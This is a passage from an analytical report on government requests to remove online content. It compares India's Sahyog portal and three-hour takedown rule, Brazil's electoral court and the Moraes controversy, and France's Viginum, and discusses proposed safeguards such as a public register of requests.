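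Platforms report far higher figures, partly because theirs cover more than Sahyog. X told the Karnataka High Court that it received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 (91%), according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. By contrast, platforms had left up about half of what the FBI flagged before American elections. X was suing the Indian government for much of the first half of 2025, so the 91% probably reflects the consequences of refusing more than the quality of the requests.

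Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. The government says that most takedowns in the last two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, found that most of the content taken down after youth protests in 2026 was political. Both claims could be true because they cover different periods and posts. If 1% of the content Meta restricted was lawful political posts, that would be 54,400 posts.

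The group's list of about 40 cases from 2026, SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty*, gives an idea of what the political takedowns look like:

- The news site The Wire briefly lost its Instagram account in India after it published a satirical cartoon about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.
- The magazine Caravan received a takedown order for a post showing a real India Today cover from 2002, which called Modi a "Hero of Hatred".
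- Police in Siwan district asked X to remove posts about the alleged lynching of a young Muslim, including three by a journalist who had reported it. They called the posts "objectionable, misleading and fact-less".
- Meta's platforms removed a fact-check by Alt News, which had shown that a video supposedly of Sikh separatists joining a protest in Delhi was nearly a month old and came from somewhere else.

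The Alt News post is a false positive, a rebuttal that resembles the claim it corrects. In the Siwan case, the police may have known that the reports were wrong, but they also had an interest in how people described a killing in their district.

SFLC.in campaigns against takedowns and chose its own examples. It often can't tell whether a government asked for a removal or a platform acted under its own rules. In August 2026, Meta removed dozens of posts criticising Kerala's state government, which denied requesting this. Meta told a broadcaster that it had acted on a legal request from the government, but nobody has established who sent it. The restrictions also don't only affect the government's usual opponents. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (March 2026) reported that two prominent right-wing Instagram accounts had also become unavailable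 in India without explanation. Both had recently criticised new government rules for universities.

### The government's case

The government told the court that its system deals with the spread of unlawful content. Half of the Home Ministry's notices to X concerned public order, according to Madhyamam. During the general election of April and May 2024, the government flagged 761 web addresses to X. One notice listed 115 of them, for an allegedly doctored video meant to influence the vote. A forged video can set off violence between religious communities, and a district official may be the first to learn that it is fake.

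India's size is also an argument for a portal. Without one, dozens of police forces would write to every company separately, and the companies would have to work out which of them had the authority to do so. A shared system leaves a record as well. In October 2026 the Supreme Court said it expected "much more" from Sahyog in detecting and removing child abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026).

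All this supports a fast takedown channel for scams, abuse images and forged videos, which officials can usually identify without taking political sides. But the law doesn't limit the channel to such material, and officials can also use it against a cartoon about the prime minister. If the government published the record of requests, it would help to show how often that happens.

### X's lawsuit

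X filed its suit in March 2025 and called Sahyog a "censorship portal". It argued that officials may block posts only under section 69A, with its safeguards. It relied on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015, partly because of those safeguards.

On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in a 351-page judgment. According to Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey's *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, his main reason was that the rule behind Sahyog notices is a duty of care that platforms must observe to keep their safe harbour, so it was neither vague nor beyond the ministry's powers. He also held that only citizens can invoke the constitution's guarantee of free speech, which excluded X Corp, an American company, according to Informist's *HC junks X Corp plea against govt's content blocking orders, Sahyog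 portal* (2025). He called the portal "an instrument of public good".

The duty-of-care argument works if a platform is willing to defend a user's post in court, but platforms rarely have a reason to, since one post earns them almost nothing. The citizenship argument is harder to accept. It excludes the party that receives the notices and has the money to sue, while the Indians who wrote the posts, whom it would allow to sue, often never see a notice. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2025 that Russia had violated Google's own freedom of expression. The Indian judge also refused to let DigiPub, an association of Indian digital publishers, join the case. *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*, a column in The Leaflet, accuses the judge of "paying lip service" to the limits on state power over speech.

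X appealed. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted the appeal and three related cases, including a second by Kamra, while it considers the government's request to move them all to the Supreme Court, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's case indefinitely in September. Officials can still send takedown notices while those courts are not reviewing whether the notices are legal.

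The government says that the Bombay and Karnataka courts read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* correctly points out that the courts ruled on different provisions, one about what users may not post and the other about how platforms must remove illegal posts. A Sahyog notice has to allege an unlawful act, whereas the fact-check unit needed only to find a post false. In practice the difference can be small. The Siwan police, for example, did not need a fact-check unit to declare reports false in a matter that concerned the state.

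### Three hours

On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended the rules again, with effect from 20 February. Platforms must now label realistic AI-generated audio, images and video, and take steps to detect unlawful ones themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The deadline for removing a post after a government notice or court order fell from 36 hours to three. The deadline for intimate images published without consent is two hours. The shorter deadlines cover all unlawful content, including posts unrelated to AI, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026).

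*MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials say 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral. They are right about the speed, since in the simulation of tweets from the 2020 US election, removing a false claim helped most within the first half-hour.

But three hours leave reviewers almost no time to judge a post. A single reviewer handling the 2024 notice, which listed 115 addresses, would have had 94 seconds for each under the new rule. X received about 160 requests a day in early 2025, or one every nine minutes. A large company can hire more reviewers, but they still can't ask the author for evidence, wait for news reports or go to court within three hours. Singh expects platforms to rely more on automated systems, which could remove parody, satire and political comment.

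Software may already be making some of these decisions. In July 2026 Instagram twice removed an Alt News post about a film set in Kashmir. The third version stayed up after Alt News deleted two mentions of Burhan Wani, a militant commander whom Indian forces killed in 2016. That looks like a keyword filter, although Instagram hasn't confirmed it. Another outlet, Maktoob Media, had a video about a protest removed within minutes of uploading it. A platform that removes whatever an official flags, or anything similar, skips the human check that rejected most wrong flags in the worked example.

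### What the author learns

Indian users have most often lacked notification, the element of due process they need before they can use the other four. Surya and Usmani describe a film critic, Prashanth Rangaswamy, who learned from X that the IT ministry had asked for his satirical post about a political party to be blocked. An Instagram user in Delhi never found out who was behind the restriction of their video about reserved seats for women in parliament.

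At the start of December 2026 the ministry advised platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). If platforms comply, users will finally have a stated allegation to contest. The advice does not cover orders under section 69A. The ministry has also considered a rule that would make its advisories binding, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Such a rule would strengthen the advice on notifying users, but also any objectionable advisory the ministry might issue.

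Users who see a takedown notice can make it public, as SFLC.in did in November 2026. X had forwarded the group requests in the name of the Delhi Police that targeted 42 web addresses, according to *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (York, 2026). The addresses included accounts belonging to SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation, two groups that document takedowns. The stated grounds included hate speech and alleged defamation of the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS. By 8 November neither the police nor the government had confirmed that the notices were genuine, according to *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026). A platform with three hours to act may not have time to check, and an author who never receives the notice can't ask whether it is genuine.

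## Brazil: an electoral court that detects, judges and orders removal

In Brazil the demand to remove a post often comes from a judge, whereas in India an official can have a post removed long before any judge looks at the request. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises national elections, writes the campaign rules, collects reports of disinformation from the public and orders platforms to delete posts. Its staff have also searched for such posts themselves. During the 2022 election, the court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, was also leading criminal inquiries into disinformation as a Supreme Court justice. In 2024 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported on WhatsApp messages in which his Supreme Court staff asked the TSE's disinformation unit for reports.

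### One court, many jobs

Brazil handed its elections to judges in 1932 to stop politicians from rigging them. Three of the seven members of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) are Supreme Court justices, one of whom is always its president. The court counts the votes and also rules on complaints about campaigning. Electoral judges also have "police power", an administrative power to stop illegal campaigning even if nobody has complained. Under the TSE's case law, however, a judge may not open a case on his own initiative in order to fine someone.

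The court began a programme against disinformation in 2019 and added an alert system, now called SIADE, in June 2022. Anyone may use it to report claims that are wrong or out of context and could harm an election, according to TSE's *Sistema de alertas*. *Saiba como combater a desinformação eleitoral com o sistema de alerta*, published by the left-wing group Democracia Socialista, lists the categories, which include mass messaging, hateful speech, data leaks and "serious disturbance of the democratic environment". The last category is harder to recognise than a data leak and could cover a great deal of ordinary politics.

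In 2024 the TSE opened a joint centre with prosecutors, the justice ministry and other public bodies. Under the centre's procedures manual, TSE's *Anexo Portaria nº 386 de 27 de maio de 2024* (2024), citizens, member bodies, regional electoral courts and partner institutions can file reports through SIADE, and each report gets its own number. The number is a safeguard because it lets people later find out who reported what, and when.

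A SIADE report is a flag, which becomes a notice if the TSE forwards it to a platform. The TSE can also order removal, so by design it combines two roles that the European Commission's draft guidelines would keep apart.

### The resolution of October 2022

On 20 October 2022, ten days before the runoff between President Jair Bolsonaro and his predecessor Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the TSE adopted a resolution that Moraes had drafted. It banned people from spreading claims they knew to be untrue, or had taken seriously out of context, that damaged the integrity of the election, including the voting and the count. TSE's *Resolução de 20 de outubro de 2022* (2022) sets out the court's powers:

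| Situation | What the court could do |
|---|---|
| A post with such claims | Order its removal in a reasoned decision, with a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for every hour after the second |
| The same, from two days before the vote to three days after it | The fine starts after one hour |
| A copy of something on which the full court has already ruled | The president alone lists the addresses and orders removal, with the same fines |
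| An account that habitually spreads such claims | Suspend it temporarily and bar its owner from opening or using others |
| A platform that repeatedly disobeys | The president may block access to it for up to 24 hours, and the period doubles with each further breach |

At the time, R$100,000 was about US$19,000. A platform that missed the deadline by a day would have owed at least R$2.4 million for a single post.

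The rule on copies was the main novelty. According to Peduzzi (2022), Moraes described the usual case as someone who wins a removal order, sees the same content spreading elsewhere and asks for the order to cover it. But the court's president could order the removal without a new request from a party or prosecutors, Brasil de Fato reported. Romania's electoral bureau, by contrast, could act only on the exact links in a complaint, so networks could spread content faster than the bureau could respond.

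Extending a ruling to identical copies has some merit, because software can match them and the full court had already judged the message. But people can post identical content for different purposes. A journalist, for example, may repost a false video to show that it is false. The court's president had to list each address, so someone should have looked at each copy, but the resolution gave the person who posted it no hearing before the order.

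Moraes defended the speed by citing a 436% rise in political violence on social media since the 2018 campaign. He also said that reports of disinformation forwarded to platforms had increased by 1,671%, according to Congresso em Foco. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the court had opened its public alert system only that June, and people file more reports when reporting is easier.

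The Ministério Público Eleitoral, the electoral branch of the prosecution service, challenged the resolution in the Supreme Court. In a filing, the Ministério Público Federal pointed out that freedom comes first in the constitution's description of the society Brazil should build. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the resolution before the runoff.

The court stretched the idea of disinformation in a ruling from the same month. Brasil Paralelo, a conservative media company, had posted a video on Twitter about corruption under Lula. Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, the judge in charge of the case, refused to remove it because he saw nothing untrue in it. Four judges, including Moraes, overruled him and gave Twitter 24 hours to delete the video. Moraes called it a "manipulation of true premises" that produced "second-generation disinformation", according to Itabira Online. Brasil Paralelo called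 the removal request censorship. If true statements can add up to disinformation, people can only guess in advance what the judges will allow, which is hard for ordinary users when the judges themselves disagree about the same video.

### The WhatsApp messages

On 13 August 2024 Folha began publishing its investigation, based on messages between Moraes's aides from August 2022 to May 2023. The aides included Airton Vieira, a judge who assisted Moraes at the Supreme Court, and Eduardo Tagliaferro, who headed the TSE's disinformation unit and produced its reports. According to Folha, as quoted by Brasil de Fato, Moraes "informally requested via WhatsApp" specific reports on Bolsonaro's allies. The TSE then sent the documents to the Supreme Court's "fake news inquiry", where at least some served as a basis for decisions.

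That inquiry was already unusual because the Supreme Court's president had opened it in 2019 without a request from prosecutors and assigned it to Moraes. The messages seemed to show the same pattern in individual cases. A judge's office picked a person and asked another office under the same judge for material about them. It received a report that looked as if the electoral court had sent it unprompted, and the judge then ruled on it.

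Critics say this breaches due process, because a defendant who reads such a report can't tell that the judge's own staff ordered it, and so can't question why. Senators allied with Bolsonaro announced that they would collect signatures for Moraes's impeachment, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). They had a political interest, since the reports were about their side, but that doesn't affect the merits of the due process objection.

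Moraes's office denied any irregularity. Congresso em Foco reported the office's claim that all the procedures were official and documented in the inquiries, with the full participation of the prosecutor general's office. In the statement printed by Itabira Online, the office argued that the inquiries had sent requests to many public bodies, that the TSE's police power entitled the court to report on illegal activity, including disinformation and coup attempts, and that the reports were simply descriptive. Prosecutor General Paulo Gonet and some of Moraes's fellow justices also defended him.

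In Congresso em Foco's *Alexandre de Moraes agiu na legalidade, diz Barroso sobre reportagem da Folha*, Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the Supreme Court, says the requests looked informal because nobody sends official letters to himself. Information was passing from the president of the TSE to the judge in charge of the inquiries, and Moraes held both positions.

Barroso's explanation is convincing and removes some of the suspicion of a plot, but as a defence it concedes the main point. Two offices write to each other formally so that a third person, such as a defence lawyer or an appeal judge, can see what one asked of the other. In the system Barroso describes, that record was missing because one man held both posts.

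The messages continue for more than six months after the runoff on 30 October 2022. The election unit was still sending reports to a criminal inquiry long after the vote, which fits Citron's account of censorship creep fairly well, even if each report was accurate.

The dispute created another conflict of roles when Moraes ordered the federal police to investigate how messages written by his own aides had leaked, according to Itabira Online. Police in São Paulo had held Tagliaferro's phone for some days in 2023, after an arrest in an unrelated matter. Tagliaferro later became a witness for Moraes's critics. A Senate committee invited Tagliaferro and two judges who had worked for Moraes to discuss a report about an alleged secret task force behind the mass arrests of January 2023. Only Tagliaferro agreed to speak, according to the Senado Federal's record. No court has ruled that the requests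 were illegal.

### What the court was defending

Bolsonaro spent years telling Brazilians, without evidence, that their electronic voting machines were open to fraud. He narrowly lost the 2022 runoff to Lula, and many of his supporters camped outside army bases to demand that the military intervene. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup.

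The court's defenders think this settles the argument about urgency. The head of state made false claims about the vote itself, and people acted on them. The threat hasn't gone away either. Democracia Socialista's *Ataques à democracia e à votação eletrônica são retomados pela extrema direita* (2026) reprints a text by Lula's Workers' Party accusing Bolsonaro's sons Flávio and Eduardo of reviving the attacks on the voting system. The party was campaigning against Flávio at the time, so its account is not neutral.

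The storming is a good reason for fast orders against false claims about the vote count, which an electoral court knows better than anybody. It does much less to justify removing a video that contained no false statement. It can't explain the missing paperwork, because a formal request takes minutes to write and the inquiries into the storming lasted years.

### The 2025 ruling on platforms

Until 2025, Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. Unlike in Europe, a notice from an official or a member of the public gave the platform no legal reason to delete anything.

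On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that the article was partly unconstitutional because it protected fundamental rights too weakly. Platforms may now be liable if they leave up criminal or otherwise illegal content after a notice. Victims of insults and defamation, including politicians, still need a court order. Platforms must act against a list of grave content, including calls for a coup, terrorism and child sexual abuse, without waiting for a notice, and are liable for systemic failures. The court presumes them liable for illegal content in paid adverts and bot networks.

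The ruling also extended the TSE's method beyond elections. Once a court has found a post unlawful, every social network must remove identical copies when notified, without needing another judgment. The Supreme Court left the TSE's own election rules in place.

Like the Indian system, the ruling is part of a general move towards holding companies liable after notice, which gives them an incentive to delete when in doubt. Brazil's exception for defamation is an important difference. But "calls for a coup" can be hard to tell from angry talk about an election, and a company deciding alone will tend to protect itself by deleting the post.

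### The election of October 2026

Kassio Nunes Marques had become president of the TSE by the time Brazil voted on 4 October 2026, with a runoff between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed him to the Supreme Court, and he had been one of the three dissenters in the platform case.

The TSE signed memoranda of understanding with the platforms in July, and the one with Facebook covered reporting channels and direct messages to voters (TSE, *Eleições 2026*, 2026). In August Nunes Marques set up an election security group that included the federal police, the intelligence agency Abin and the armed forces (Jornal de Brasília, *Com PF, Abin e Forças Armadas, Nunes Marques monta estrutura de segurança*, 2026). Protecting polling stations requires such a group, but the history of the disinformation unit makes it questionable whether the group should also see reports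 about what people post.

Several counts of the court's work exist, and they measure different things:

| Number | What it counts | Earlier election |
|---|---|---|
| 16,775 | Reports to SIADE from 16 August to the week before the runoff | |
| 9,571 | Cases about disinformation and irregular online campaigning in all electoral courts, up to 1 October | About 3,400 in 2022 |
| 804 | TSE cases about technology in the presidential race, up to 21 October | 325 in 2022, 388 in 2018 |
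| 41 | TSE removal decisions involving Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, up to mid-September | |

The first figure comes from PB Agora's *Aprenda como denunciar desinformação eleitoral ao TSE* (2026) and equals about 260 reports a day, few enough for people to read. The second comes from Spagnuolo's *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (2026), which found that cases about disinformation and digital propaganda had risen from 4.1% to 11.4% of all election cases. Most concerned irregular campaigning on the internet, so the increase doesn't show that lies had tripled. The third comes from Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). None of these figures measures what share of SIADE reports were correct or how many removal orders the full court later reversed.

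Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026) summarises 41 decisions that a Brazilian newspaper found by searching the court's notice board. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a poor authority on disinformation, but the cases it describes are specific. Both sides won some of them. Nunes Marques ordered the removal of posts linking Lula to the criminal gang PCC, and Flávio Bolsonaro won the removal of posts linking him to another gang, Comando Vermelho. The court also had an AI-made video removed in which Jair Bolsonaro appeared to ask people to vote for Lula.

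The court refused some requests, letting Lula's campaign keep adverts about Flávio's relationship with the former banker Daniel Vorcaro because they were based on real facts. But it removed another Lula advert that described Flávio as accused of money laundering without mentioning that the case had been closed in 2022. The omission made a true statement misleading, and anybody could check the missing fact. This decision applied the 2022 idea much better than the Brasil Paralelo ruling did. A few decisions had nothing to do with truth. For example, the court suspended the song "Rap do Silva" because it left out the name of Lula's running mate.

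The rules on AI caused more difficulty. For 2026 the court banned deepfakes, required labels on AI-made material and added a blackout starting 72 hours before the vote (Mann, 2026, *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote*). On 25 July an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, addressed his party's convention in a synthetic voice and endorsed his son. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, describes this as a way around a ban on his communications. In early September the judges agreed on a definition of a deepfake and then found nothing to punish in the avatar (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*). The court therefore settled the meaning of its own ban a month before the vote, after campaigns had long been making videos.

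The free-speech group ARTIGO 19 (2026) welcomed parts of the 2026 rules, including new transparency requirements and a duty on platforms to give users due process. It had reservations about the long blackout, the rules for deleting accounts of people who don't exist, and the reversed burden of proof for synthetic content. Reversing the burden could leave a person to prove that a real video is real. Freely available detectors did badly on the deepfakes of 2024, so nobody should have to disprove a detector's result in the last week of a campaign.

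On the evening of the first round, Nunes Marques gave the court's assessment of its own work, saying that the plan with the platforms had worked and that there was no sign of foreign interference (Maia, 2026, *Nunes Marques diz que El Niño e abstenção são principais preocupações*).

*Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026) reports that by 24 October, the day before the runoff, the TSE had barred Nikolas Ferreira, a member of Congress allied with the Bolsonaros, and the influencer Pablo Marçal from publishing false posts until the vote, with a fine of US$20,000 per post. Unlike a removal order, which covers a post that a judge has read, an order about future posts makes the speaker guess what the judge will consider false. Faced with a fine that large, a cautious person would also leave out some things that are true.

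### When the judge also starts the case

A court is in several ways a better recipient of flags than a ministry. It must give a legal basis and reasons for its decisions, and the TSE (2026) maintains a public repository of rulings on disinformation. The losing party can appeal to the full court. When a campaign complains about its rival, the judge hears from lawyers on both sides, and the mixed results of 2026 suggest that this works tolerably well. An appointee of Jair Bolsonaro ordered the removal of attacks on Lula, which to an outsider is a strong sign of independence.

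Most of that depends on someone outside the court bringing the case. If the court's own staff find a post, or its president extends an old ruling to a new web address, nobody has argued for the author and the judge is checking his own office's work. Mariya Avagyan's trial in Russia had a similar flaw because there was no prosecutor, and the European Court of Human Rights found it unfair. That court has no authority over Brazil, but its reasoning applies to any country.

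Platforms also can't act as a check on the TSE by rejecting its orders, as Twitter did with the US State Department's list of Chinese accounts. In 2024 Moraes, acting for the Supreme Court, blocked X across Brazil for more than a month after it defied his orders. Court orders should be binding, but that means other judges have to correct the court's mistakes. This review is weak because single judges made many of the 2026 decisions, the full court that can review them includes those same judges, and three of the eleven justices of the Supreme Court above it also sit on the TSE.

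The full court can still reverse an order after the campaign, but by then it is too late, as it was in Romania. Investigations into abuse of power, which could lead to a winner losing office, take longer. By late October the TSE had admitted 12 of them in the 2026 race, and lawyers for the campaigns expected judgments closer to the 2030 election.

Brazil could keep its fast orders and fix the worst of these problems. The staff who collect reports could pass them to prosecutors, who would decide whether to ask for an order. Every request between the two courts could go through the numbered system that the TSE has run since 2024. If a report by a judge's own staff became evidence in a criminal inquiry, a different judge could hear the case.

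## Safeguards: France's Viginum and proposals for government flagging

In Brazil one court can look for a false post, judge it and order its removal, but France has split up these jobs. Viginum, a state service founded in July 2021, looks for covert foreign campaigns on public platforms but cannot order removals. Its founding decrees also limited what data it could collect, how long it could keep the data and whose campaigns it could study. In early 2026 the government loosened two of those limits.

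### What Viginum may look for

Viginum belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister. It had 56 staff at the end of 2024, according to the annual report by Viginum (2025). It can classify a campaign as foreign digital interference only if it meets four conditions:

1. It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.
2. The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
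3. Someone spreads it, or intends to, deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means.
4. A foreign state or other foreign body is directly or indirectly involved.

The last two conditions matter most because they exclude people such as a French pensioner who believes a Russian lie and repeats it. Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, told members of parliament at a closed hearing in April 2026 that Viginum was not meant to be a "ministry of truth". He said that the restriction to foreign campaigns guards against mass surveillance of what the French say to one another (minutes in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2026).

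The second condition can cover true material. Marc-Antoine Brillant, then the head of Viginum, told the same hearing that about 80% of operations exploit true material and 20% invent something, so most operations can meet the condition only by being "misleading". Similar reasoning led judges in Brazil to remove a video that contained no false statement. That is less likely in France, where a campaign must also involve foreign actors and fake accounts or similar methods.

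Viginum has to look at an account before it can tell whether the account is foreign. In 2024 it appears to have detected 259 suspicious phenomena and tied 174 of them to foreign interference. (Brillant, however, put the number of foreign operations that year at about 300.) If the remaining third of the 259 cases were something else, or Viginum could not trace them, some probably involved French users, whom the rules on collecting data protect.

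A December 2021 decree allowed Viginum to collect only public content, and only from platforms with more than five million monthly visitors in France. Viginum published the list of 16 platforms. It could not enter closed groups or private messages, or use facial or voice recognition, and it had to delete what it collected within four months.

The 2026 decree removed the five-million threshold because some operations start on very small platforms. It also lengthened the retention period (slightly, according to Roche) so that the service could build up knowledge of long-lived networks. The data-protection authority, CNIL, approved both changes. The purpose stayed the same, so this isn't censorship creep in Citron's sense, but the service can now read posts in much smaller communities.

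In exchange, the government strengthened the ethics and scientific committee that follows Viginum's work. The committee receives every analysis the service writes, makes recommendations and publishes an annual report. It now also supervises data collection day to day and gives a public opinion on Viginum's own annual report. At the end of 2024 its eight members included a judge from France's highest administrative court as chair, two journalists and a computer scientist.

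But the committee is not fully independent. It sits within the SGDSN, as does Viginum, the service it oversees. One member was deputy head of the interior ministry's cyber command, and another sat on the board of Arcom, the media regulator that receives Viginum's findings. The committee can advise and publish, but neither Viginum's report nor Roche's evidence mentions a power to stop an operation.

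### How Viginum exposes an operation

A Viginum analyst starts with a suspicious account or website and follows technical traces to find whoever published the material first. This can take six hours if the network is already known, and two and a half months if it is new. Viginum's work ends once it has described the operation. Brillant explained that the agency gathers clues and leaves proof of who is responsible to other services, especially the intelligence agencies.

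Between September and December 2023, Viginum analysed a network of 193 websites that it named Portal Kombat. The sites reposted material in bulk from Russian news agencies, official sites and pro-Russian accounts, and published almost nothing of their own. Of the sites, 147 were older portals for Ukrainian and Russian readers, and another 41 targeted Russian speakers in Ukraine. Only five, including one in French, targeted countries that supported Ukraine. Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea. On 12 February 2024, the French, German and Polish foreign ministers jointly denounced the network.

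This case was much stronger than the State Department's list of supposed Chinese accounts because it concerned sites run by a named company and outsiders could examine the published evidence. But exposure did not stop the network, which registered 31 new sites in one week in April 2024. Another pro-Russian operation, Storm-1516, has been just as persistent. Viginum had linked 77 operations to it by May 2025 and more than 160 by April 2026.

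### What it passes on, and to whom

Viginum sends notices about fake accounts to platforms, which check the accounts against their own terms. It reports suspect French web addresses to AFNIC, the body that manages the .fr domain. It gives information to Arcom, France's Digital Services Coordinator, and can contribute to investigations under the Digital Services Act. In national elections, it can alert the authorities that oversee the vote. The SGDSN also gives Paris prosecutors technical help with criminal investigations.

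The municipal elections of March 2026 tested this system. A committee of officials and independent regulators, chaired by Roche, met weekly to decide what to do about each finding. The SGDSN published a bulletin every Friday, even when there was nothing to report, and had issued eleven by late April. Viginum found four or five large operations, which targeted candidates from many parties and reached few people. Platforms closed accounts faster than usual.

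Roche thought the platforms did so partly because they knew the bulletins were coming. Platforms, he said, don't like being pilloried. The Global Engagement Center (GEC) also used publicity to pressure Twitter. Viginum's use of it is easier to defend because the SGDSN announced the bulletins in advance, but a platform might still close an account rather than appear in one. Neither Roche nor Brillant told the hearing how many notices the platforms had rejected.

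Arnaud Le Gall, a member of parliament from the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked why Viginum had tied an attack on a centrist candidate in Paris to Storm-1516 but named nobody for attacks on three candidates from his own party. A newspaper had traced those attacks to Israeli companies, and Le Gall suspected that it is easier to accuse a hostile country than a friendly one. Roche replied that Storm-1516 was a familiar network and that the other investigation was still going on. That is plausible given how long new cases take, but a finding in June comes too late to help candidates who lost in March.

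Viginum also faces pressure to widen its remit. Jérémie Iordanoff, a Green member, asked for an observatory of open foreign influence, which Viginum does not cover. In mid-2025 the interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, had his staff work on a version of Viginum for his own ministry, but it was never created, according to Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026). The ministry runs the police and domestic intelligence, so the plan would have moved flagging much closer to the officials who make arrests.

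The 2027 presidential election will test the remaining limits on Viginum. In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, gave it more resources, according to *Ingérences étrangères* (Paquette, 2026). By October the interior minister was counting about a hundred foreign digital operations since the summer, and senators were complaining that a new bill against interference did not go far enough, according to *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026). Brillant was leaving Viginum to start a private counter-interference agency with the advertising group Havas (Boursorama, *A sept mois de la présidentielle, départ du patron de la lutte*, 2026). The limits on Viginum do not apply to that agency.

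### Citron's four remedies

Danielle Citron addressed her 2018 proposals to platforms, which receive the requests and can refuse them. She asked for clear definitions, accountability, transparency and an ombudsman.

Clear definitions are meant to stop officials from stretching a term such as "inciting hatred". The main objection to publishing them is that adversaries can read them too. Foreign operators do adapt, and Brillant said that they now mix manipulated information with opinion, hire private firms as intermediaries and use AI to make fake accounts post at irregular, human-looking times. But these tactics evade detection methods, and keeping the definition secret would not prevent them. France publishes its four conditions, and an operator who stops using fake accounts to avoid them loses a useful tool. The objection is stronger for exact thresholds, such as how many posts an hour trigger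 a flag.

Citron's idea of accountability includes platforms examining government requests more strictly than ordinary complaints. A British case shows what can happen when they don't. In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a track by the drill rapper Chinx (OS), saying it could provoke violence. Meta removed an Instagram post containing the track. A reviewer restored the post after the user appealed, but Meta removed it again after a second police complaint. Meta also deleted 52 other posts with the track, and its automated systems removed the track another 112 times.

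Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews some of the company's decisions, overturned the removal that November, finding too little evidence of a credible threat. It also learned that the police had made 286 requests about drill music to online companies in a year, and that 255 had led to removals. Stricter review costs money, and a small platform may not have staff who can question a police force's reading of a lyric. Meta could afford the review in this case, but its specialists deferred to the police.

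The ombudsman, an idea Citron took from newspapers, would give users someone outside the moderation team to turn to. The Oversight Board is the closest thing any platform has tried. Meta set it up with $130 million, and in 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and decided twelve cases. An ombudsman for government flags would have far fewer cases. France's ethics committee can receive every analysis because Viginum produces only a few hundred cases a year. A committee overseeing a scanner that produced 58,500 flags could only check samples.

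### A public register of government requests

In three decisions between July 2021 and November 2022, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish how many removal requests governments make under the company's own rules and what happens to them. Meta already counted requests based on local law. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics first published in 2018 and revised in 2021, ask all platforms for similar figures and ask governments to report their own requests.

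Republicans in the US Senate have proposed three bills on officials' contacts with platforms. Bill Hagerty's Disclose Government Censorship Act would require officials to reveal contacts about restricting speech. Rand Paul's Free Speech Protection Act (2023) would require regular public reports and let citizens sue. Ted Cruz's JAWBONE Act would let people claim damages. Congress has not passed any of these. The consent decrees of 2026 restrict what some agencies may do, but they are a poor substitute for a record of what all agencies ask platforms to do.

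A register of flags addresses the secrecy of most flagging channels. It could have given British MPs the number of notices, which ministers withheld. It could also have given the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* the evidence they lacked to connect a particular official to a particular removal.

The strongest objection to a public list of alleged falsehoods is that it would help spread them. It could also repeat libels and reveal the addresses of people endangered by a post. Lumen, a database of takedown requests at Harvard, deals with this by hiding full web addresses from casual visitors and giving researchers wider access. A government register could list the agency, date, platform, rule cited and outcome without reproducing the post.

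Lumen also shows the weakness of voluntary registers. Twitter, one of its main contributors, stopped sharing takedown requests with it in April 2023. Reporting to the EU's database of moderation decisions is compulsory, but some trusted flaggers could not find most of their notices in it.

A harder problem is that publishing a notice about a fake network during a live investigation can warn the people running it. Roche described the same dilemma for Viginum. Outside elections, the agency prefers to keep watching an operation so that it can trace the source. During the municipal campaign, it published early and accepted that it would learn less. A register could let an independent reviewer see each entry immediately and the public see it after a fixed delay.

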